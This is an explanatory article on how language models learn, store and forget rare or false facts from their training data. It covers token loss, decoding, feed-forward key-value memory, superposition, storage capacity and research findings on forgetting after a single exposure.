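# Rare and false facts in training data: whether a single false association can surface in a language model's answers

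## How a model learns from text, and what makes a fact rare or false

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, most of them web pages, and almost all the information about the world in its answers comes from those documents. Some of the pages contain false statements. Can the model later repeat a false statement that appeared on only one page, and can anyone predict when it will?

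Models sometimes learn facts that occur only a handful of times in their training data, even though a single page is a tiny share of the text. The main training set in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, holds 6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A page of 600 tokens makes up one ten-billionth of that. The training procedure is the same whether an obscure claim is true or false.

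### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* explain that common words are usually on the list whole, while uncommon words are split into several tokens. A rare surname may take three or four tokens, and the model has to get each one right to produce the name.

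At every position in a text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that ends by naming Virginia Woolf as the writer of "A Room of One's Own". A model that predicts the last two words well has also learned who wrote the book.

Training scores each prediction by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next:

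loss = −log p

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. In an invented example, an engineer named Airey built a lighthouse at Skerrin, but one web page credits it to a man named Moss. When training reaches the name on that page, the "right" next token is Moss (treating the surname as one token), because that is what the page contains. If the model had given Moss a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

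The training program then changes the model so that the loss would be smaller next time. What it changes are the weights, the numbers inside the model that hold what it has learned. For every weight the program computes how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, and a gradient update moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

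new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

The learning rate is a small number that the developers set.

The worse the model predicted a page's text, the more the page changes the model. The model gives each candidate token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If p is a token's probability, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is p − 1 for the token that came next and p for every other token. With Moss at 0.01, the slope for its score has a size of 0.99, close to the maximum, and the update raises that score. If Airey stood at 0.6, the same update lowers Airey's score, with a slope of 0.6. Had the model already given Moss a probability of 0.99, the page would have changed almost nothing. A surprising falsehood therefore has a larger effect per exposure than a familiar one, though the program averages the loss over a whole batch of text before each update,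 and the next batch shifts the same weights in other directions.

The formula has no term for truth, so pages that name Airey and pages that name Moss go through the same arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin note that the training algorithms they describe have no way to ensure that the generated text is correct.

Developers apply this procedure in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest, and its text comes mainly from the web. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller set of texts, such as medical documents or examples of questions with good answers, commonly with the same loss. A false page can make up a much larger share of this smaller set. A page that is one ten-billionth of a pretraining set would be one thousandth of a fine-tuning set of a thousand pages of similar length. It would also come late in training, with less text after it to reverse its effect on the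 weights.

### From probabilities to an answer

Given a question, a trained model produces probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule then picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. Random sampling instead draws a token in proportion to its probability. Most chat systems use some variant of random sampling because greedy text tends to be dull and repetitive. The usual variant divides the model's scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely token.

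Jurafsky and Martin give an example with four candidate tokens, whose probabilities at temperature 1 are 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent. The top two have 59 and 32 percent at temperature 0.5, and 95 and 5 percent at 0.1. Suppose the most likely token is the correct name, Airey, and the second is a false one, Moss. With the same model weights, no user would see the false name under greedy decoding, but a third would under sampling at temperature 1, and one in twenty at 0.1. A model can therefore have learned a falsehood that does not appear in its answers, and a test that checks only the most likely answer from a single query can miss a strong false association.

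### Facts, exposures and the long tail

Researchers commonly write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). *RPDR* (2026), a method for answering questions about obscure subjects, uses this form. A false association is a wrong link between a subject and an object that a model has learned, whether from one document or many. An exposure is one time during training that the model processes a text stating a given fact.

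Exposures are very unequal. The counts in this table are invented, but the shape is realistic.

| Subject, relation, object | Exposures |
|---|---|
| France, capital, Paris | 2,000,000 |
| Dante, birthplace, Florence | 30,000 |
| A regional novelist, birthplace, her home town | 40 |
| Skerrin lighthouse, designer, Airey | 3 |
| Skerrin lighthouse, keeper in 1902, Pell | 1 |
| Skerrin lighthouse, designer, Moss (false) | 1 |

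Statisticians call the lower part of such a distribution the long tail. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) examined some 65,000 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, and found that a concept's frequency falls roughly as its rank raised to the power −1.23, so the thousandth concept occurs about one five-thousandth as often as the first. The tail also contains most subjects. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) found that 99.7 percent of the people, places and things in Wikipedia fall outside the most frequently mentioned group.

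Language models answer questions less accurately when fewer of their training documents contain the relevant facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 25 percent on questions with about ten relevant training documents to above 55 percent on those with ten thousand. To check whether the rare questions were simply harder, the researchers looked at human answers to a second set of questions, and found that people with the source text in front of them did best on the rare ones. They then trained a smaller model twice, once without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but barely changed it on questions that had few, because the model had mostly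 failed on those already.

That result is old and comes from old models, but the pattern has lasted. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. In the 16 models they used for their main analysis, model size and topic frequency together explained 60 percent of the variation in quality. However, topic frequency is a much coarser measure than the frequency of a single fact.

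It is less clear why models do badly on rare facts. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the expected push towards a fact during training is proportional to its frequency in the data, so a rare fact gets sparse, erratic updates that later training often overwrites. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) casts doubt on whether this is the whole explanation. It finds that the rates at which models have stored the most and least popular fifths of its facts differ by only about five percentage points, while the gap in recalling the stored facts is much wider. If this is right, a model's failure to produce a rare fact is poor evidence that the model has not stored it, and the same presumably goes for a rare falsehood.

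How often a fact appears in the training data does not by itself determine whether a model learns and retains it. Gottesman and colleagues repeatedly tested a model with one billion weights during training. It learned some facts from the rarest group, whose subject and object appeared together in only 1 to 10 passages, and lost some facts from the group whose subject and object appeared together in more than a thousand.

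All these studies depend on rough estimates of exposure. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, count the sentences that contain both the subject and the object. Kandpal and colleagues count the documents that contain both. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. Gottesman and colleagues also resolve nicknames and pronouns, so that "the team" can count as a mention of the Buffalo Bills. No method of this kind checks whether the text is true, or even whether it asserts the relation, so a page denying that Airey designed the lighthouse would count as an exposure to the fact that he did.

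*RPDR* calls a question long-tail when its subject is infrequent, which is easier to measure but riskier to rely on. Kandpal and colleagues found that the frequency of the subject alone no longer tracked accuracy when the subject and answer occurred together fewer than five times. There could be thousands of pages about the Skerrin lighthouse, only three of which name its designer.

Researchers also disagree on how few exposures make a fact rare. Kandpal and colleagues use 100 documents as one cutoff, while Christoph and colleagues use 1,024 sentences. The small models in the second study, all under half a billion weights, picked the right answer from a list for 26 to 33 percent of the facts below that cutoff and 79 to 89 percent of those above it. A fact with 500 exposures is rare by Christoph and colleagues' cutoff but not by Kandpal and colleagues'. Only singletons, facts that appear exactly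 once in the training data, can be defined without choosing a cutoff. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls them "monofacts".

### Rare is not the same as false

In the table, the keeper Pell and the designer Moss each have one exposure. One of these singletons is true and the other is false, but a reader can't tell which from the count. Falsehoods can also be common, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A developer who deleted every statement that appears only once would remove many isolated errors along with a huge number of true facts. Losing those facts would be a drawback, because *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* reports a positive association between monofacts and discovery by models.

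The rarer a fact is in the training data, the fewer correct exposures there are to counter a false one. For a page that gives Lyon as the capital of France, there are two million correct exposures in the table. There are three for the page that credits Moss, and none for a false page about a subject that no other page mentions.

A model can also get a rare fact wrong even if its training data contained no false statements about it. When asked who designed the lighthouse, it may name a better-known lighthouse engineer. *RPDR* cites earlier evidence that models confuse obscure facts with more popular ones in this way. A plausible false statement that a model presents as true is called a hallucination, whether or not a false document caused it.

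### One false page, a repeated claim and a repeated page

People who worry about false training data often have in mind a single false document that the model processes once and that nothing else supports. Two similar situations affect the model differently. A false claim may occur in many documents, as when fifty websites retell the story about Moss in their own words, or the model may process one document many times. Fifty retellings and fifty repetitions of one page both expose the model to the claim fifty times, but the retellings put the claim in fifty different contexts, while the repeated page contains the same tokens each time.

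Ordinary data preparation produces all three. Developers usually begin by removing copies. For *Dolma* (2024), an open training set of 3 trillion tokens, they removed 53.2 percent of the web documents because another document had the same address, and then 14.9 percent of the remainder, mostly exact duplicates. Such deduplication reduces fifty verbatim copies to one but doesn't remove fifty retellings of the same fact.

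Some developers then put repetition back. The recipe for the model *K2-V2* (2025) uses the number of copies a page had on the web as an indirect sign of quality, giving a weight of 3 to a page with two to five copies and a weight of 10 to a page with more than a thousand. A false page that many sites had copied word for word would then be one document with several exposures. Training can also make more than one full pass, or epoch, through the entire set, which multiplies the exposures of every fact without adding a document. Gottesman and colleagues trained versions of their models for one, two, four and six epochs.

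Most experiments on false facts repeat a claim or a document, because the effects of a single exposure are hard to measure. Their results do not necessarily apply to a false claim that appears on only one page.

### Three views of an isolated falsehood

On one view, a single false statement has no lasting effect because one exposure changes the weights very little, and later training on other text gradually erases that change.

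Others hold that a single surprising statement can distort a model's answers about other subjects. Training on the new text can raise the probability of its words in contexts to which it has no logical connection, an effect researchers call priming.

Another view is that people blame false documents for errors those documents did not cause. When a model has learned too little about a rare fact, it guesses, and it would have given the same wrong answer even if every page in the training set had been correct.

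The disagreement is partly about how many false documents it takes for a model to learn a false association, and whether their absolute number matters or only their share of the data. It is also about what determines the answer when the weights hold both a true association and a false one. Another question is where a particular error came from, which could be a falsehood in the training data, a guess, or a web page the system fetched when the user asked. The last question is whether developers can find and correct one false fact among billions of weights without disturbing the rest. If they can't, they have to keep the falsehood out of the data or train the model again.

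## How a transformer stores and recalls a fact

Large language models are usually transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of similar blocks. For every token position the model keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token and whatever the blocks have added about it so far. Each block adds to this list twice. Its attention heads copy in information from earlier positions in the text, and its feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) processes each position separately:

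new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last block, the model compares the hidden state at the final position with a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The model doesn't look up a document in this process, so if it can name the designer of the Skerrin lighthouse, the link between the lighthouse and the name has to be somewhere in the weights.

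### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work like a lookup table that allows partial matches. The first of the layer's two weight matrices, K, is a list of keys. The second, V, holds one value for each key. Every key and every value is itself a list of numbers, as long as the hidden state x. The layer measures how well x matches each key and adds up the values in proportion:

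FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Here x · k₁ is a dot product, which multiplies each number in x by the number in the same position in k₁ and adds the results. The function f commonly replaces negative dot products with zero, so a key pointing away from x contributes nothing.

Suppose a hidden state has only four numbers. The first two identify a lighthouse, the third supports the name Moss as the next word, and the fourth supports Hale. The layer has two keys, one for Skerrin and one for a second invented lighthouse at Varness, which Hale designed. Training has associated Skerrin with the false designer.

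| Subject | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Skerrin | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0), Moss |
| Varness | (0.2, 0.98, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1), Hale |

When the text is about Skerrin, x is (1, 0, 0, 0). It matches the first key with strength 1 and the second with strength 0.2, so the layer's output is (0, 0, 1, 0.2). Adding this to x gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1, 0.2), which still identifies Skerrin and also favours Moss.

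Real layers are much larger and messier. The model Geva and colleagues examined has 16 layers and 247 million weights. Each layer has 4,096 keys, and each key has 1,024 numbers. They chose 160 keys at random, collected the 25 training passages that best matched each key, and asked graduate students what those passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". The upper layers had more keys for topics, such as television shows.

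The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each one into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top word was the word that followed the best-matching passage. In the lower ten layers, it almost never was. From the eleventh layer on, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, but most values still could not be interpreted this way.

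Most predictions also came from many keys together. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's keys, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value in it. When a value agreed with the layer's output, the word was often a very common one like "the" or "of". The two-row table therefore illustrates the arithmetic well but doesn't accurately show where a fact is stored. The study also looked at text patterns in general and did not test whether particular facts have their own keys.

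### Interference between subjects

The same table shows how a fact about one subject can affect the output for another. The two keys have length 1 (after rounding), so their dot product, 0.2, equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. When the text is about Varness, x is (0.2, 0.98, 0, 0), and the output is (0, 0, 0.2, 1). The 0.2 in the output comes from the false name Moss, which is stored for Skerrin and appears here at a fifth of its strength.

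Hale still scores much higher, at 1 to 0.2. But if the layer stored no designer for Varness, the leaked 0.2 would be the only support for any name. A subject the model has learned little about is therefore more vulnerable to interference than one with a strong association of its own.

Training has the same effect, even though nobody chooses the keys and values. For a single weight matrix, the gradient update from one page is a product of two lists: the input to the matrix, and the correction to its output that would lower the loss. The input acts as a key and the correction as a value. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) makes this exact, by expressing any linear layer that developers train with gradient descent as a key-value system over its training examples. If x is the input for Skerrin and x′ the input for Varness, a page about Skerrin changes the output for Varness by

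learning rate × (x · x′) × correction

With inputs of length 1 and a similarity of 0.2, that is again a fifth of the change for Skerrin. The result is exact only for a single linear matrix with fixed inputs, but a real update changes every layer at once, including the earlier layers that produce x and x′.

Networks can suppress weak matches with a bias, a constant that many feed-forward layers add to each match before applying f. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a bias in its version of the formula. In the example, a bias of −0.3 would turn the match of 0.2 into −0.1, which f sets to zero, but it would also cut the full match from 1 to 0.7. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same trade-off in small trained networks, which remove rare and small interference but also shrink the signals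 they keep.

Interference also depends on the form of the layer. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified version of the feed-forward layer in many current models, which multiplies two transformed copies of the input. The layer's response depends roughly on the square of the similarity, so a similarity of 0.2 produces interference of about 0.04. A plain linear memory would produce interference of 0.2, so a real model can show less interference than a linear memory.

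### Superposition

A model could avoid interference altogether if every subject had a key at right angles to all the others. But a hidden state with 1,024 numbers allows at most 1,024 such directions, and models represent far more people, places and things than that.

Networks can instead use directions that are nearly at right angles, which lets them represent more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) named this superposition. A feature is any property that corresponds to a direction in the hidden state. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, illustrates superposition with five features in a plane, whose directions form a regular pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbours. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a reading along the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is interference from the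 second.

Five directions are crowded in two dimensions, but for any fixed limit on overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The arrangement works as long as few features are present at the same time, because those few interfere little with each other. It suits facts about obscure subjects well, since almost no text mentions both the Skerrin lighthouse and the Varness lighthouse.

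Superposition also means that many facts share the same weights. In the simplest model of such a memory, which Garcia and colleagues take as their starting point, one matrix W stores all the facts as a sum of products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Each product is a matrix the same size as W, so every weight in W is a sum with one term for each fact. In a matrix that stores ten thousand facts, the link from Skerrin to Moss contributes a little to very many weights, and each of those weights also helps store the other 9,999 facts. The link is still definite, because multiplying W by the Skerrin key produces mainly Moss. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) answers the worry that superposition would rule out stored facts by arguing that the associations hold between directions in the hidden state instead of between individual units of the network.

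How much interference a fact can tolerate depends on how high the other values score. Garcia and colleagues count a fact as stored if the layer's output gives the right value a higher score than any other, and they call the difference in scores the margin. The margin combines the signal from the fact's own key with the total interference from other facts, which they call cross-talk. For Varness in the example, the signal is 1 and cross-talk reduces it by 0.2, leaving a margin of 0.8.

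With thousands of facts, the leaks partly cancel because they push towards different names. For keys and values that point in random directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the cross-talk in their layer grows no faster than

√(F log F / (m × d))

up to a constant, where F is the number of facts, d the length of the hidden state and m the number of units inside the layer. Since m × d is proportional to the number of weights, putting four times as many facts into the same layer slightly more than doubles this limit. In real models the directions are not random. Similar subjects cluster, and the same analysis gives a lower margin when they do.

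How well this picture describes a large language model is an open question. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear what carries over from its small networks to real ones. Simple counting is enough to show that directions must be shared, but how much two particular subjects interfere has to be measured.

### The three steps of recall

The key-value picture describes a single layer. To produce an answer, a model has to combine the subject with the relation, which may be several words away. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how this happens in GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion weights). They gave each model about 1,200 incomplete sentences that state a subject and a relation, and kept only those it completed correctly.

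When a model completes the sentence "The Skerrin lighthouse is the work of", the early feed-forward layers first add information about the lighthouse to the hidden state at the last token of its name, the first position from which attention heads can reach the whole name. The enriched hidden state might then support words such as "coast", "lamp" and "Airey". Next, attention carries the relation, "is the work of", to the final position. Last, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the designer's name from the enriched hidden state and add it at the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

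The researchers found evidence for enrichment by converting hidden states into ranked lists of words. At the last token of "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". To measure this across many subjects, they took the top 50 words for each subject and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. In GPT-2, the average of the subject's original token representations gave only 4 percent, so most of the information must have come from the layers. When they switched off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, the share fell by about 88 percent. Switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30 percent.

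Researchers traced how information reaches the final position by blocking attention between chosen positions over a range of layers. Blocking access to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, and blocking access to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the other words had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did, so the researchers concluded that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

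For the extraction step, the researchers checked whether any attention layer's output at the final position had the model's answer as its top word. In GPT-2, this was true for 68 percent of the sentences, compared with 31 percent for feed-forward layers, so attention is the more common route but not the only one. Just before extraction, the answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's hidden state, so the heads do more than copy the top-ranked word.

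Some attention heads store facts themselves, as well as moving around facts stored in feed-forward layers. In 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39 percent of those in GPT-J, a head's weights mapped the subject directly to the answer. In GPT-2 these mappings were spread over 150 heads.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that converting hidden states into words gives only an approximate reading, especially in early layers. Blocking attention in some layers also doesn't remove information that moved between positions in earlier ones. The study used only sentences that the model completed correctly, so it doesn't directly show how a model arrives at a false answer.

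Later work supports parts of this account. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, linked recall mainly to early and middle layers. Disabling the parts they identified cut accuracy on recall questions by 15 percent and left reasoning almost unchanged. This is weak support, because although their abstract mentions three families of models, the experiments it summarises use only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 60 questions. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-style models, but finds that attention matters more in Qwen models.

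### How much a model can store

Researchers measure a model's capacity for facts in bits per weight. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so identifying one designer among a thousand equally likely candidates takes about ten bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with between one million and half a billion weights on biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer at random, so the data contained about 48 bits of information per person, not counting the name. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, whatever their shape, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per weight.

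By this measure, ten bits about a lighthouse's designer would use up the capacity of five weights after 1,000 exposures, though no one could identify five specific weights that hold them. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer of a nearly full model, it could lose much more than that layer's proportional share of the facts, but they mention this experiment only briefly and omit its details. They also trained models without feed-forward layers, and these still stored close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures. At 100 exposures, leaving out the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention can evidently store facts too, but a model without feed-forward layers does worse on the less frequent ones.

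Capacity falls sharply when the training data also contains a lot of rarely repeated text. In another experiment, one eighth of the training tokens came from biographies that were repeated many times, and the rest came from biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. The table gives the capacity for facts about the first group. The figures for mixed data are the 1 bit at 100 exposures divided by the reductions that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

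| Training text | Exposures per fact | Approximate bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 1,000 | 2 |
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Seven eighths junk | 100 | 0.05 |
| Seven eighths junk | 300 | 0.33 |
| Seven eighths junk | 600 | 0.67 |
| Seven eighths junk | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| Seven eighths junk, marker on the useful text | 100 | 0.5 |

"Junk" here means biographies whose facts are rarely repeated, not false ones, since both groups of biographies are invented. When the junk instead came from only 1,000 people, whose facts recurred constantly, it did no harm. The marker in the last row is a special token at the start of each useful biography, similar to a website's name at the top of a page. It helped because the model could learn which texts contained facts that would come up again. Such a marker would therefore also help a model learn a falsehood that keeps recurring on the marked pages.

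The people in the large junk pool come closest to singletons in this experiment. Each appeared an average of 0.05 to 0.2 times during training, so most never appeared and most of the rest appeared once. Allen-Zhu and Li call the model's ability to learn from them negligible. This is evidence against a strong effect from a single exposure, at least for small models and random facts. But the result is an average over a very large group, so it does not rule out a model occasionally learning a fact from one page.

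The experiment also tested the effect of repeating the same wording. In one version of the data, the model processed a single fixed biography of each person 1,000 times. In another, the wording varied from one exposure to the next. Capacity was similar in both, though slightly lower with fixed wording. But earlier work by the same researchers had found that a model trained on fixed biographies could continue the memorised text but could almost never answer questions about the person, such as when their birthday was. A model may therefore memorise a false page that is repeated word for word in training, yet rarely give the false claim when asked about it.

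In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small models, mostly under 20 million weights, on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction has to come from memory. Doubling the numerical precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The two estimates differ partly because a model trained on biographies also uses capacity for the wording around the facts, which the lower estimate leaves out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats them as the ends of a range from 2 to 4 bits.

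Either figure is tiny compared with the training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or one two-thousandth of the size of that text. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then increasingly learned patterns that many passages share. With enough training text, the models reproduced passages from it no more often than passages they hadn't been trained on. So a model is unlikely to retain the average false page word for word, although the link between Skerrin and Moss takes up far less room than the page that states it.

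The mathematics is consistent with each weight storing a fixed number of bits. Garcia and colleagues calculated the weights of a feed-forward layer, instead of training them, so that the layer stores any chosen set of F facts. The layer needs a number of weights proportional to F log F. Picking one of F possible objects takes log F bits, so storing F facts takes F log F bits. If each weight holds a constant number of bits, the number of weights cannot grow more slowly than this in any design. Ordinary training was more efficient in practice, producing layers that stored the same facts with between a sixth and a tenth of the weights that the best constructed layer needed.

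Experiments by Garcia and colleagues also help explain why a model may fail to recall a fact it has stored. The researchers placed a feed-forward layer that already stored the facts inside a one-layer transformer and hid the subject among irrelevant tokens. Attention then delivered an imprecise copy of the subject's key. The transformer got stored facts wrong when their margin was just above zero, because a small error in the key was enough to make another value score highest. The transformer reliably recalled facts with wider margins. This fits the finding in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models store many unpopular facts they can't produce, although the experiments covered only a one-layer transformer on artificial tasks.

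### False facts in the same store

None of these mechanisms distinguishes a true fact from a false one. The key-value formula has no term for whether an association is correct. The layer that Garcia and colleagues constructed can store any assignment of objects to subjects, and the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored were of invented people. As Beckmann notes, the connections a model forms in training can be wrong, and recall works the same way when they are.

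The true and false designers of the Skerrin lighthouse therefore share the same key. In the simplest linear memory, three equal updates for Airey and one for Moss would produce an output of three parts Airey and one part Moss. Real updates vary in size, so the actual proportions would be different. The model does not store errors in a separate place that a developer could clear, and nothing in the architecture makes a false association fade faster than an equally rare true one.

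This conclusion covers only where associations are stored, and a model might represent truth in some other way. Beckmann distinguishes associations stored in the weights from beliefs that are active while a model processes a particular text. Researchers look for these active beliefs by applying simple classifiers, called probes, to the model's hidden states. A model could link Skerrin to Moss in its weights and also produce a hidden state that marks the resulting sentence as doubtful. Finding out whether models do this requires examining their hidden states as well as how they store associations.

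## The view that a single false statement has no lasting effect

A model's weights store true and false associations in the same way, so only the course of training can protect against an isolated falsehood. There is a good argument that it does. A model learns little from one exposure to a claim, and later training erodes that before the claim appears again, if it ever does. Where other pages state the truth, training on them moves the weights in the opposite direction. People who make errors independently also seldom give the same wrong answer. The supporting findings come from several research groups, most of which were studying how models learn rare facts, true or false.

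### What one exposure does

The most direct evidence comes from Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and resumed pretraining on its original data with 120 invented passages added. GPT-4 had written these in the style of Wikipedia, about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times word for word, and forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between exposures. (A step is one update of the weights, here from a batch of about 4 million tokens.) The researchers could therefore compare the effects of a single document, a repeated document, and a claim that many documents make.

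For each passage, the researchers wrote 15 incomplete sentences and recorded, after every step, the log probability the model gave to the right ending. Some sentences came straight from the passage, some paraphrased it, and some required combining several of its statements.

In all three groups, the probability rose immediately after an exposure and then fell. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for sentences that combined statements. The first exposure to a passage produced a larger gain than later ones, as expected if surprising text changes the weights most. Ten exposures raised the probability more than one did, because each new gain came before the previous one had disappeared.

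Small gains in probability have to add up before anyone notices them. In an invented example, the name Moss starts at a probability of 0.0001, and one exposure adds 0.5 to its log probability. That raises the probability to about 0.00016, a difference no user would see. Even if every gain were permanent, Moss would need about 17 exposures to reach a probability of one half.

The gains are not permanent. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting as the share of the gain that remained after the last exposure:

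share left = (log probability now − log probability before the first exposure) / (peak log probability − log probability before the first exposure)

This share fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of steps grew tenfold. For the model with 7 billion weights, partway through its training, their estimates for paraphrased passages and paraphrased test sentences correspond to

share left ≈ 1 − 0.23 × log₁₀(steps since the peak)

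About 77 percent of the gain is left after 10 steps, 54 percent after 100, and 31 percent after 1,000. Forgetting is fast at first and then slows down.

The later text did not contradict the passages, since the ordinary training data has no pages about the government of Mars. Unrelated text was enough to weaken what the model had learned. This matters for the view that isolated falsehoods do no harm, because it means a false claim can fade even if no one publishes a correction.

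### The longest gap between exposures

If a model loses the whole gain from one exposure before the next, repetition doesn't help it learn the fact. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest gap between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact, and they estimate it by extending the forgetting line until it reaches zero. They report the results as logarithms of a number of tokens without naming the base. It must be 10, because base 2 or natural logarithms would put the threshold below the size of a single batch.

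The table converts their estimates for paraphrased passages and paraphrased test sentences into tokens. The last column divides 6 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's main training set, by the gap. The result is the number of evenly spaced exposures a fact would need in a set of that size if the same threshold applied.

| Weights | Earlier training, tokens | Batch, tokens | Longest gap, tokens | Exposures needed in 6 trillion |
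|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 177 billion | 4 million | 275 billion | 22 |
| 7 billion | 500 billion | 4 million | 87 billion | 69 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 4 million | 295 billion | 20 |
| 1 billion | 494 billion | 4 million | 22 billion | 270 |
| 1 billion | 1.5 trillion | 4 million | 85 billion | 70 |
| 7 billion | 500 billion | 0.26 million | 2.5 billion | 2,400 |

In the second row, a fact with 1,000 exposures in 6 trillion tokens recurs every 6 billion tokens, or about 1,400 steps, when 27 percent of the last gain remains. A fact with 100 exposures recurs every 60 billion tokens, which is within the threshold, but only about 4 percent of the gain remains by then. The page that credits Moss with the Skerrin lighthouse has only one exposure.

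The three correct pages are 2 trillion tokens apart on average, which is far beyond every threshold in the table, so the argument that the model will forget Moss also applies to Airey. If forgetting removes isolated false statements, it also removes isolated true ones at the same rate.

The thresholds are rough. Chang and colleagues followed the model for only about 1,500 steps, or 6.3 billion tokens, after the exposures ended, so the figure of 87 billion is an extrapolation to 14 times the range of the data. They fitted the forgetting lines to passages the model had seen ten times, not once. The three estimates for the larger model also differ by a factor of more than three, with no clear trend. A declining straight line on a logarithmic scale must eventually reach zero, but real forgetting could level off and leave a small permanent trace. The researchers caution that the true threshold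 may differ from these estimates and probably varies with the type of fact and the amount of related or conflicting text.

A false page has less than the full gap in which to fade if it appears in the last 87 billion of 6 trillion training tokens, the final 1.5 percent. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which slows forgetting but should also make the model learn less from each new page.

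A fixed longest gap also implies that a false claim must make up a certain share of the training data to have a lasting effect, however large the dataset is. Experiments on data poisoning (deliberately placing harmful or false texts in training data) have tested this prediction.

### How many exposures a model needs

Before anyone followed single facts through training, researchers had compared finished models with their training data. In a 2022 study, Kandpal and colleagues linked a model's accuracy on a question to the number of relevant documents in its training data. They doubted that more data would help much with questions that had few relevant documents, because questions ranked similarly by number of relevant documents in all five of the large text collections they compared, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

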